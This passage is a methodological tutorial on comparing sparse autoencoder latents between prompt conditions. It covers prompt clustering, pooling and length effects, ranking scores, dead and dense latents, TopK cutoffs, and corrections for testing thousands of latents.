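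Another useful control compares a condition with itself. Nayan and colleagues ran harmless, byte-identical prompts through their pipeline as if they belonged to different conditions, and the measured rates differed by 0.0014 on average and 0.0083 at most. If a study uses only activations on fixed prompts, an identical rerun gives almost identical numbers, so splitting one condition at random and comparing the halves is more informative.

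The researcher should also set some prompts aside before she looks at any latent. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on half the prompts in both conditions. With 300 independent prompts per condition, the latent with the largest difference in firing rate between conditions will show a difference of about 0.13 by chance. On new prompts, the expected difference for that latent is zero. Lee used the same 85 prompts to choose the most selective latents and to display them, and warns readers about this. One of these latents fired on three of the paradox prompts (9%) and on none of the non-paradox prompts.

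The researcher should keep all prompts from one template or problem in the same set when splitting the data. Otherwise the held-out set will contain near copies of the prompts used to choose the latents. The researcher should also fix the layer, pooling rule and score before looking at the held-out set.

### How many independent prompts there are

The independent observations are prompts, not tokens. But prompts written from the same template also resemble each other, so a latent that responds to an odd phrase in one template may fire on all 30 prompts written from it.

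Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect. Suppose each of $k$ templates has $m$ prompts, every score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores from the same template have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the scores in one template has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the template's mean, and averaging over $k$ independent templates divides it by $k$:

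$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,[1+(m-1)\rho], \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. With 10 templates of 30 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.3} = \frac{300}{9.7} \approx 31.$$

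In the first version of the invented experiment, one latent had firing rates of 0.60 and 0.20 in the two conditions. The difference of 0.40 is 11 standard errors from zero with 300 independent prompts per condition, but only 3.5 with 31, which is much weaker evidence when there are 32,768 latents to test.

$n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $k/\rho$, which is about 33 with these ten templates. Adding new templates therefore helps a great deal, while writing more prompts from the same ten hardly helps.

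| 300 prompts per condition, correlation 0.3 | Effective prompts |
|---|---|
| 10 templates of 30 | 31 |
| 30 templates of 10 | 81 |
| 100 templates of 3 | 188 |
| 300 templates of 1 | 300 |

The correlation differs between latents. A latent that responds to the content of the problems may have a $\rho$ near zero and an effective sample size of almost 300 prompts. If it responds to a word in a single template, $\rho$ may be near one and the effective sample size only ten. In a paired design, the same formula applies to the differences within pairs. Their correlation is often lower, because any effect a template has on both prompts in a pair cancels out. Lee's 85 prompts come from only 17 families, and the underdetermined puzzles (those with no clear contradiction) come from just three. Lee notes that intervals calculated across prompts therefore overstate the amount of independent evidence.

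### Which tokens to read

The choice of tokens changes what the experiment measures.

Lee read latent activations only at the last token before the answer. By then the model has processed the whole prompt, and if every prompt ends in the same way, the token is identical in both conditions. But Lee found that an average of only 10.9 of 16,384 latents were active on a single token, so this choice misses most of the latent activity earlier in the prompt.

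Reading every token includes earlier activations, such as those on the words of the request. A latent for the word "step" will then differ between conditions even if it has nothing to do with reasoning.

Another option is to let the model answer and record latent activations only on the response. This is closer to what the model does with the request, but a worked solution and a bare answer are very different texts, so most of the latents that differ will only reflect the content of the text. The worked solution may also be fifty times as long.

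A compromise is to put the request before the problem and compare activations only on the problem's tokens. Those tokens are identical within each pair, so any difference in their activations must come from how the model processed the earlier request. The request has to come first because, in the usual design, a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it.

### Pooling and prompt length

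If $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ of a prompt with $T$ tokens, the four common pooling rules are

$$\max_t z_{j,t}, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_{j,t}, \qquad \sum_t z_{j,t}, \qquad \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_t z_{j,t} > 0\right].$$

A latent's activations across tokens can be summarized by their maximum, mean or sum, or by any firing, which is 1 if the latent is active at least once and 0 otherwise. The maximum picks up a brief, strong response that a mean would dilute, but it can depend on one odd token. The sum grows with every activation, and any firing ignores activation strength.

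Prompt length alone can create a difference between conditions. For example, a hypothetical latent fires at random on 2% of all tokens, always with an activation of 3, regardless of condition. If the prompts have 30 tokens in one condition and 50 in the other, the chance that it fires at least once is $1 - 0.98^{30} = 0.45$ in the shorter prompts and $1 - 0.98^{50} = 0.64$ in the longer ones.

| Pooling rule (invented numbers) | Average at 30 tokens | Average at 50 tokens |
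|---|---|---|
| Any firing | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Maximum | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With 300 independent prompts per condition, the difference in firing rate is about 4.5 standard errors. Mean pooling gives equal averages, but 55% of the shorter prompts score zero compared with 36% of the longer ones, so a test that compares whole distributions could still detect a difference.

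For other latents, mean pooling makes the score depend on prompt length. If a latent fires exactly once in every prompt with an activation of 6, its mean is 0.20 over 30 tokens and 0.12 over 50, while its maximum and sum are 6 in both. No pooling rule avoids length effects for every latent, so it's better to match prompt lengths across conditions.

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models see connections that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, a model reads 39 statements about two groups of animals. The proportion of good deeds is the same in both groups, but one group has twice as many statements, and the models tended to prefer it. In another task, a model judges whether two events that may be a coincidence are connected. Mai and colleagues then added a reminder to judge by proportions,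 or to weigh the evidence, and compared SAE activations with and without it. Because the reminder made the prompt longer, they had to deal with unequal lengths.

They used sum pooling, which tends to give higher scores to the prompts with the reminder because they are longer. In the animal task, activation on latents for negative behaviour rose by 9% to 17% in three models. In the coincidence task, activation rose on latents for analytical reasoning and fell on latents for details of the story. They repeated the analysis with mean pooling and report similar conclusions.

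Comparing mean and sum pooling is a weaker check for the animal task, which used the ratio of positive to negative activation. Dividing both by the same prompt length leaves that ratio unchanged. The check is more useful for the coincidence task, which used percentage changes. Extra text would lower the story latents' activation under mean pooling but not under sum pooling, so a fall under both is fairly convincing.

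A placeholder about as long as the reminder, which asked for a clear, well-formatted answer, produced smaller or inconsistent changes, so length and generic instructions don't explain the main result. The reminder's wording still might, because latents rose for the same ideas it mentions. The reminder in the animal task includes "harmful/careless/irresponsible", and the one in the coincidence task asks for alternative explanations and evidence on both sides. The latents may have fired on the reminder itself. Pooling only over the tokens that both versions share would test this.

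### Five scores for a difference

After pooling, the researcher needs a score to rank the latents. For each latent, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be its firing rates in the two conditions, $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ the means of its pooled scores, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard deviations.

- **Firing-rate difference** is $p_1 - p_2$. It is easy to explain but ignores how strongly the latent fires.
- **Mean difference** is $\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2$. It includes strength, so latents with large activations tend to come out on top.
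- **Cohen's d** is $(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2)/s_p$, where $s_p = \sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}$ for conditions of equal size. It measures the difference in standard deviations.
- **ROC-AUC** is $P(X_1 > X_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X_1 = X_2)$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the scores of a random prompt from each condition. It is 0.5 when neither condition tends to score higher and 1 when every score in the first condition is above every score in the second.
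- **Log ratio** is $\log_2\big((\bar{x}_1 + c)/(\bar{x}_2 + c)\big)$, where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It measures proportional change, and some people calculate it from firing rates instead.

Two invented latents show how much the choice matters. The rare latent fires on 30 of 300 prompts in one condition and 3 of 300 in the other, and its score is 4 whenever it fires. The common latent fires on every prompt. Its scores are roughly normal, with a mean of 11 in one condition and 10 in the other, and a standard deviation of 2 in both. The constant $c$ is negligible here.

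| Score (invented numbers) | Rare latent | Common latent | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate difference | 0.09 | 0 | Rare |
| Mean difference | 0.36 | 1.0 | Common |
| Cohen's d | 0.40 | 0.50 | Common |
| ROC-AUC | 0.545 | 0.64 | Common |
| Log ratio | 3.3 | 0.14 | Rare |

Both rankings are reasonable. When the rare latent fires, the prompt comes from the first condition 91% of the time, but the latent doesn't fire on most prompts, so it separates the conditions poorly overall. If a latent has the same score whenever it fires, its ROC-AUC is $0.5 + (p_1 - p_2)/2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the fractions of prompts it fires on in each condition. A latent that fires on 10% of one condition and never on the other therefore has a ROC-AUC of only 0.55.

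The same disagreement appears in the evaluation-awareness data. Latent 134 has a larger mean difference than latent 15800 (6.0 against 4.9), but its activation rises by only 17% on testing prompts, while latent 15800 becomes nearly five times as active.

Each score can also be misleading in its own way. Mean differences are in the dictionary's units, which aren't comparable between latents unless the decoder directions have equal length. Log ratios can be huge for latents that fired on only two or three prompts. Cohen's d is hard to interpret when most scores are zero, and it can become enormous when a latent fires consistently in one condition and never in the other. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports average values of 5.1 for GPT-2 Small and 7.2 for Gemma 2 9B, although 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Each latent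 specialized in one category of text, such as Python code, and the comparison was with unrelated text, so large values are expected.

ROC-AUC and the two firing rates are a sensible choice for a first analysis. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the scale of a latent's activations, and the firing rates reveal rare latents that ROC-AUC scores too low. None of the five scores accounts for the number of prompts, so each needs a measure of uncertainty. The analysis also needs a correction for testing thousands of latents.

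### Dataset diffing

Jiang and colleagues built a complete procedure, dataset diffing, on the firing-rate difference. They pass the texts through a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and encode its activations at layer 50 with an SAE that has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 came with labels. The differing latents therefore describe the texts and are not evidence about what happened inside the model that wrote them.

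For each latent, the method takes the maximum activation over a document's tokens and records whether the latent fired. The main text counts documents with more than one active token, while the appendix counts those with at least one. To compare one dataset with several others, the method takes the share of the target's documents in which the latent fired and subtracts the highest share among the other datasets. A latent therefore scores above zero only if it is more common in the target than in each of the others.

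The method considers only latents that differ between the datasets by more than 0.03, and keeps up to 200 with the largest differences. Because existing labels can be wrong, a language model writes a new label for each latent from ten documents that activate it and ten that don't. With another prompt, a language model condenses these labels into at most ten hypotheses about how the datasets differ. Finally, a language model judge checks every response for each hypothesized property, and the reported difference is calculated from those judgments, not from the latents.

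In the tests on known differences described earlier, the top five latents scored 0.8 for tone and 0.75 for genre. For the tone test, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in 13 styles. The genre test compared film descriptions from one genre with 500 from outside it. GPT-5, shown both datasets and asked for the main difference, scored 0.78 for tone and 0.90 for genre, so the SAE was about as good as GPT-5 on tone and clearly worse on genre.

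The SAE did better than the language-model baselines in comparisons of many models. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models each, using answers to 1,000 chat prompts. For the baselines, a language model listed differences between answers to the same prompt, then summarized or clustered them. The SAE's hypotheses had larger average differences, and more of them passed the judge's check. For example, Grok-4 was 46 percentage points more likely than any of the others to offer further help. With only two models or prompts to compare, the SAE's hypotheses passed about as often as the baselines' and covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the distinctive answers.

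The SAE method also used fewer tokens, mainly because it can reuse each model's encoded answers.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarized | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

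This is the basis for the claim that language models cost two to eight times as much. The claim assumes that all tokens cost the same, although a 70-billion-parameter model processed most of the SAE method's tokens in the first and third comparisons.

The procedure has no significance test for latents, and its threshold of 0.03 is stricter for some latents than for others. With 1,000 independent documents per dataset, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022 for a latent that fires on half of them, so such a latent will often exceed the threshold by chance. For a latent that fires on 2% of documents, the standard error is about 0.006, so 0.03 is a strict cutoff.

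The judge provides a second measurement, but on the same responses that suggested the hypothesis, so it can't show that the difference would appear in new ones. A hypothesis counts as valid if the judge finds a difference of more than one percentage point. For a property present in 10% of 1,000 responses from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so some valid hypotheses may be noise. Differences of 20 or 40 points are far too large to be noise, but they could partly reflect length, because a longer response has more chances to activate a latent and to contain the property the judge checks for.

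## Latents that never fire, seldom fire or nearly always fire

In the invented experiment, many of the 32,768 columns in the table of scores will contain only zeros, and a few will contain no zeros. A column of zeros can come from a dead latent, which doesn't fire on any text, or from a working latent whose feature never occurs in these 600 prompts. To tell these apart, the researcher has to run the dictionary on a large sample of ordinary text and record how often each latent fires.

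Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. A near-dead latent fires occasionally, but much less often than a typical latent in its dictionary. A dense latent fires on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 10%.

### How the count depends on the sample

If a latent fires at random on a fraction $f$ of tokens, the chance that it never fires on any of $N$ tokens is $(1-f)^N$, or about $e^{-fN}$.

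| Firing rate | Silent for 24,000 tokens | Silent for 1 million | Silent for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 | 79% | under 0.01% | almost never |
| 1 in 1 million | 98% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.8% | 90% | 37% |

The invented prompts have 24,000 tokens, so a latent's failure to fire on them is very weak evidence that it is dead. Real latents also fire in bursts, because a document that mentions a subject once tends to mention it again. Long stretches without firing are therefore more common than the formula predicts.

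The number of latents that count as near-dead also depends on the threshold. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained small TopK SAEs that select 256 of their 2,048 latents on each token, so each latent would be selected on 12.5% of tokens if all fired equally often. Over a million tokens, 99.3% of the latents were selected at least once, so hardly any were dead. But 75.4% were selected on less than 1.25% of tokens, a tenth of the uniform rate. These are near-dead only by the standard of that dictionary, since the average latent in the invented experiment fires on just 0.15% of tokens.

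### Why latents die

Suppose $p_j$ is the pre-activation of latent $j$ and $w_j$ is its encoder row. On each token, the gradient that updates the encoder row is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial p_j}\,x.$$

When the latent is outside the active set, its activation $z_j$ is zero, and a small change in $p_j$ leaves it at zero. The middle factor is therefore zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. The decoder direction gets no gradient either, because it is multiplied by zero in the reconstruction. A latent that fires on a few tokens still gets a gradient from those tokens, but one that is inactive on every token gets none, so it stays inactive unless some other part of the SAE changes.

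Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that many latents are dead before training starts. In their example, one activation coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The large coordinate can determine whether a latent fires, almost regardless of the text. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation on every token, so the latent always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so it never fires.

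They measure the problem by $\gamma$, the size of the mean activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it. With random initial weights, the expected share of latents whose pre-activations are negative on every token is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. At $\gamma = 1$, this is about one latent in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is 39%. With TopK the total is higher, since a latent with positive pre-activations can still fail to rank among the top $K$ on any token.

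This cause matters less for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tested, while 72% of the latents were dead in the same kind of SAE trained on AlphaFold3. However, latents that fire at first can still die if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high.

### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues credit Jermyn and Templeton (2024) with another method, ghost gradients, which computes a separate reconstruction from the dead latents and uses it to give them a gradient.

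Gao and colleagues developed a similar method called AuxK. It takes the error $e$ left by the normal reconstruction and trains the dead latents to predict it:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains only the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest scores on the token. The usual settings are $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$, or a power of two near half the activation's dimension, and $\alpha = 1/32$. The extra loss adds about 10% to the computation. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" attributes most of its reduction in dead latents to the combination of this loss and tied initialization, which starts each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column.

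AuxK doesn't revive every latent. According to Simon and colleagues, it applies ReLU before computing the extra reconstruction, so a latent whose score is negative on every token still gets no gradient. They found that AuxK mainly prevents latents from becoming permanently negative during training. They prefer to start the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant offset from the beginning.

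Having fewer dead latents doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. On the protein model ESM3, rescaling each activation vector reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE then captured fewer known biological concepts than one trained on the original activations. Centring the activations did improve the dictionary. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE four times as wide.

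### Dead latents in large dictionaries

Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic dictionary were alive, so about 65% were dead. In their own 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, 7% were dead.

Two later studies also give figures, though neither used a standard SAE on a language model's residual stream. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applied SAEs to text embeddings for medical search. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents at one layer help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

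| Dictionary | Latents | Remedy | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | 16 million | AuxK, tied initialization | 7% |
| Gemini embeddings, K = 64, *Explanations that Transfer* | 9,216 | None | 29.4% |
| Gemini embeddings, K = 64, *Explanations that Transfer* | 9,216 | Auxiliary loss | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU, Zhuo and colleagues | 32,768 per layer | Auxiliary loss | 41.2% |
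| Qwen3-8B, three TopK variants, Zhuo and colleagues | 32,768 per layer | AuxK | 3.0–3.2% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because *Explanations that Transfer* counted latents that never fired on its own corpus and queries, while Zhuo and colleagues used the last 8.2 million training tokens. An auxiliary loss may not be enough to prevent dead latents, since many latents in the JumpReLU experiment died if the sparsity penalty reduced the number of active latents too quickly.

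Llama Scope used no auxiliary loss and reports that dead latents were "rarely an issue" in its SAEs. However, when $K$ was fixed throughout training, some latents stayed inactive until halfway through. Llama Scope therefore started with $K$ equal to the activation's dimension, 4,096, and reduced it to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. In the narrower dictionaries, one latent in eight is active on each token at the start, and one in 655 after the reduction. Most latents therefore get some gradient before $K$ reaches 50.

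A low L0 makes dead latents more likely, even in artificial data made entirely of sparse linear features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 known features, about 34 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. At an L0 of 15, dead latents increased despite an auxiliary loss in BatchTopK SAEs, which set one limit on active latents for a whole batch of tokens, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must also reconstruct the activation without the rest. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, so they were near-dead rather than dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think training had settled on a poor solution.

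Matryoshka SAEs had dead latents partly because the usual auxiliary loss trained every dead latent on the error of the full dictionary, which is much smaller than the error left by the first latents alone. Using a separate auxiliary loss for each group of latents reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them. SAEs with an L1 penalty had no trouble with dead latents if the penalty increased gradually. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had no dead latents but recovered the known features poorly.

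### What silent latents do to a comparison

A dead latent has zero activation in both conditions, so it can't produce a false positive, but it can leave a feature without a latent to represent it. If the model represents the request for reasoning but no live latent responds to it, the researcher may find nothing however many prompts she writes. An empty result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the feature, because the information may be in the reconstruction error or spread over several latents that each change too little to notice.

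A latent that never fires on a researcher's prompts can't produce a false positive, even if it fires on other text. She can remove these latents to reduce the number of tests, as long as she ignores the condition labels when choosing which to remove.

Near-dead latents are riskier because they can look perfectly specific to one condition by chance. Suppose a latent fires on 3 of the 600 prompts and is unrelated to the condition. The chance that all three prompts come from the same condition is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$. If the dictionary has 1,000 such latents, about 250 of them will appear to fire in one condition only. It therefore helps to report how many prompts each latent fired on.

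### Latents silenced by a TopK budget

A live latent can also fail to fire when its feature is present. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 by paraphrasing texts. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on a paraphrase, given that it fired on the original.

They trained three SAEs for each combination of three widths and three values of $K$. The table gives the results for rare latents, which they define as latents that fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time. A case counts as near the cutoff if the last selected score and the first rejected score differ by less than 0.01.

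| K | Average sensitivity of rare latents | Cases near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. A larger budget leaves room for more rare latents but makes them less reliable, because it lowers the cutoff to a level where many latents have nearly the same score. A small change in wording can then reorder them. At a width of 12,288 and $K = 128$, the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

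Not all of these dropouts are errors. A latent that responds to a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes the word. A larger $K$ also counts more weak activations as active, which could lower the average even if the strong ones remained as stable. Some latents dropped out because their own score became negative, not because others outranked them. The evidence that latents near the cutoff are unreliable is stronger than the evidence that competition explains the whole decline.

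Under TopK, competition between latents can create or hide a difference between conditions. Suppose a latent's score is 2.0 on a token in both conditions, but the 50th-highest score on that token is 1.8 in the answer-only prompt and 2.1 in the step-by-step prompt. With $K = 50$, the latent fires only in the answer-only prompt, whereas with a fixed threshold of 1.9 it fires in both. Llama Scope has an advantage here because its released form uses a fixed threshold, while *Qwen-Scope* still uses TopK.

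A fixed threshold can also silence latents if it is set too high. Zhuo and colleagues trained one of their TopK variants with a limit on active latents shared across each batch, then gave each latent its own threshold for use after training. They set this threshold to the latent's smallest selected activation in each training batch, averaged over batches. The average left out batches in which the latent never fired, so the thresholds were too high, especially for latents that rarely fire. The number of active latents per token fell from 360 during training to 289 afterward. Llama Scope's method avoids this bias because it chooses the threshold based on the total number of active latents.

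Researchers can detect this kind of silence by saving the pre-activations as well as the activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that, at the nouns it studied, about 80% of the latents that had stopped firing had pre-activations close to zero and only a few had strongly negative ones. In the example above, the two pre-activations are equal, so the researcher would know that the difference comes from the cutoff. Pre-activations also contain the interference that the cutoff is meant to remove, so they are better for checking candidates than for finding them.

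### Dense latents

Dense latents are hard to describe from the texts that activate them, which is one reason to suspect that they are artefacts. Another, from Simon and colleagues, is that a large constant offset in the activations can produce latents that fire regardless of the text. Some researchers have therefore added penalties to the training loss to get rid of dense latents.

Sun and colleagues argue that many dense latents represent something real. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. This shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but latents that encoded only a meaningless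 constant offset could give the same result.

Their better evidence comes from working out what individual dense latents do:

- Some track the token's position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Some respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not to function words.
- In the middle layers, some seem to track the current topic, so their meaning changes from one text to another.
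- In the last layers, some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that start with a particular letter, and a few affect how uncertain the model is about the next token.

Steering gives some support to the idea that a latent's meaning can depend on context. Sun and colleagues steered the model along the directions of pairs of middle-layer latents and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the most successful pairs, that judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A label based on general text could therefore be useless for such a latent. In total, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

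McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with a penalty on frequent firing, which prevented dense latents from forming. The penalty makes the dictionary easier to read, but it doesn't remove information about position or uncertainty from the model's activations. The SAE may spread that information over several sparser latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

A dense latent usually fires at least once in every prompt, so its per-prompt firing rate is 1 in both conditions and can't distinguish them. Its mean activation may still differ because of prompt length. For example, if a latent's activation is 0.1 times the token's position, its mean is 1.55 in a 30-token prompt and 2.55 in a 50-token prompt. Comparing only the problem's tokens helps if they start at the same position in both conditions.

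Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Because activations can't be negative, the SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along one line. If the conditions differ along that line, one latent may be more active in the step-by-step prompts and its partner in the answer-only prompts. The researcher should check the directions of any dense latents on her list and count each opposite pair as one finding.

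## Testing thousands of latents at once

Suppose the request for reasoning has no effect on any latent, and the researcher tests all 32,768 at the usual significance level of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so each test has up to a 5% chance of a false positive. She should expect up to 0.05 × 32,768 ≈ 1,638 false positives. Many will have labels that sound relevant, because a dictionary this large has plenty of latents for mathematics, instructions and explanations.

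False positives can outnumber real findings even when there are real effects. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives an example with 10,000 latents, of which 100 truly differ between two groups of texts. A study that finds all 100 will also report about 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of its list will be wrong. Neuroscientists know the problem from a dead salmon that Bennett, Miller and Wolford put in a brain scanner in 2009. Parts of the fish appeared to respond to photographs until they corrected for the number of tests. (Their study gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its title.)

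### Matching the test to the data

The right test for a single latent depends on whether the prompts are paired and whether the score is binary (the latent fired or didn't) or a pooled activation.

| Score | Separate prompts | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fired or not | Fisher's exact test | McNemar's test |
| Pooled activation | Mann–Whitney rank test, or a permutation test | Wilcoxon signed-rank test, or a permutation test within pairs |

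Fisher's exact test fixes the total number of prompts on which the latent fired and computes how often randomly assigned condition labels would divide those prompts at least as unevenly. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all 600 scores and compares the ranks between conditions. Its statistic is a rescaled ROC-AUC. The signed-rank test ranks the differences within pairs by absolute size, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences.

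The choice of test matters for the two invented latents from the comparison of scores. Fisher's test gives the rare latent, with 30 firings against 3, a p-value of about $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The common latent fires on every prompt, so Fisher's test gives it a p-value of 1, while the Mann–Whitney test on its activations gives about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. Running both tests and keeping the smaller p-value gives each latent two chances to produce a false positive, so the researcher should either choose one test in advance or count both in her correction.

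For matched pairs, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the latent fires on exactly one of the two prompts. Under the null hypothesis, it is equally likely to be either prompt. Suppose a latent fires on 150 of the step-by-step prompts and 120 of the answer-only prompts. Fisher's test, which treats the prompts as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.02. But if the latent fires on both prompts in 115 pairs, only on the step-by-step prompt in 35 and only on the answer-only prompt in 5, McNemar's test gives $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$. Its p-value is smaller because pairing removes the variation between problems.

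A t-test works poorly on this kind of data. It assumes that the difference in means, divided by its estimated standard error, follows a known bell-shaped curve. When a latent scores zero on almost every prompt, both the difference and its standard error depend on a handful of activations. Suppose a latent scores 4 on five of the 300 step-by-step prompts and 0 on every other prompt. The t-test gives p = 0.025, but Fisher's test gives 0.061. With 20 such prompts instead of five, the t-test's p-value is too large instead, at about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ compared with $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ from Fisher's test. If one of the original five scores is 40 instead of 4, the t-test's p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.17, because the large score raises the standard error proportionally more than it raises the difference in means.

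### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. For the whole dictionary, the cutoff is

$$\frac{\alpha}{m} = \frac{0.05}{32{,}768} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. So with $m$ tests at a level of $\alpha/m$, the chance of any false positive is at most $\alpha$. This is true however the latents relate to each other, even if they correlate strongly. Testing four layers instead of one makes $m$ four times as large.

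Bonferroni misses many real differences because it guards against even one false positive. That makes sense if a single mistake would be serious, but a researcher who plans to check 40 candidates by hand can usually tolerate two bad ones.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg published a less strict procedure in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the latents reported. For a chosen FDR $q$, the steps are:

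1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $kq/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below this line.
4. Report the $k$ latents with the smallest p-values.

Here is an invented example with ten latents and $q = 0.05$, so that the line is $0.005k$ and the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.005.

| Rank k | p-value | Line | At or below the line | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
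|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Report | Report |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Report | Report |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Report | – |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Report | – |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Report | – |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No | – | – |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | No | – | – |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | No | – | – |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.045 | No | – | – |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | No | – | – |

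The fourth latent's p-value is above its own line, but the procedure still reports that latent because the fifth p-value is below its line. This rule is easy to code incorrectly. *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification* (2026), which tests about 5,600 features of brain recordings, defines its significant set as the features whose p-values are each below their own line. Taken literally, that definition would drop the fourth latent here.

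The line comes from estimating how many true null hypotheses will pass by chance. If $m$ null hypotheses are true and the cutoff is $t$, about $mt$ of them will pass. Suppose 8,000 latents in the invented experiment fire often enough to be worth testing. With $q = 0.05$, the researcher can report 40 latents if the 40th smallest p-value is at most $40 \times 0.05 / 8{,}000 = 0.00025$. At that cutoff, 8,000 true nulls would produce two false positives on average, which is 5% of the 40 reported.

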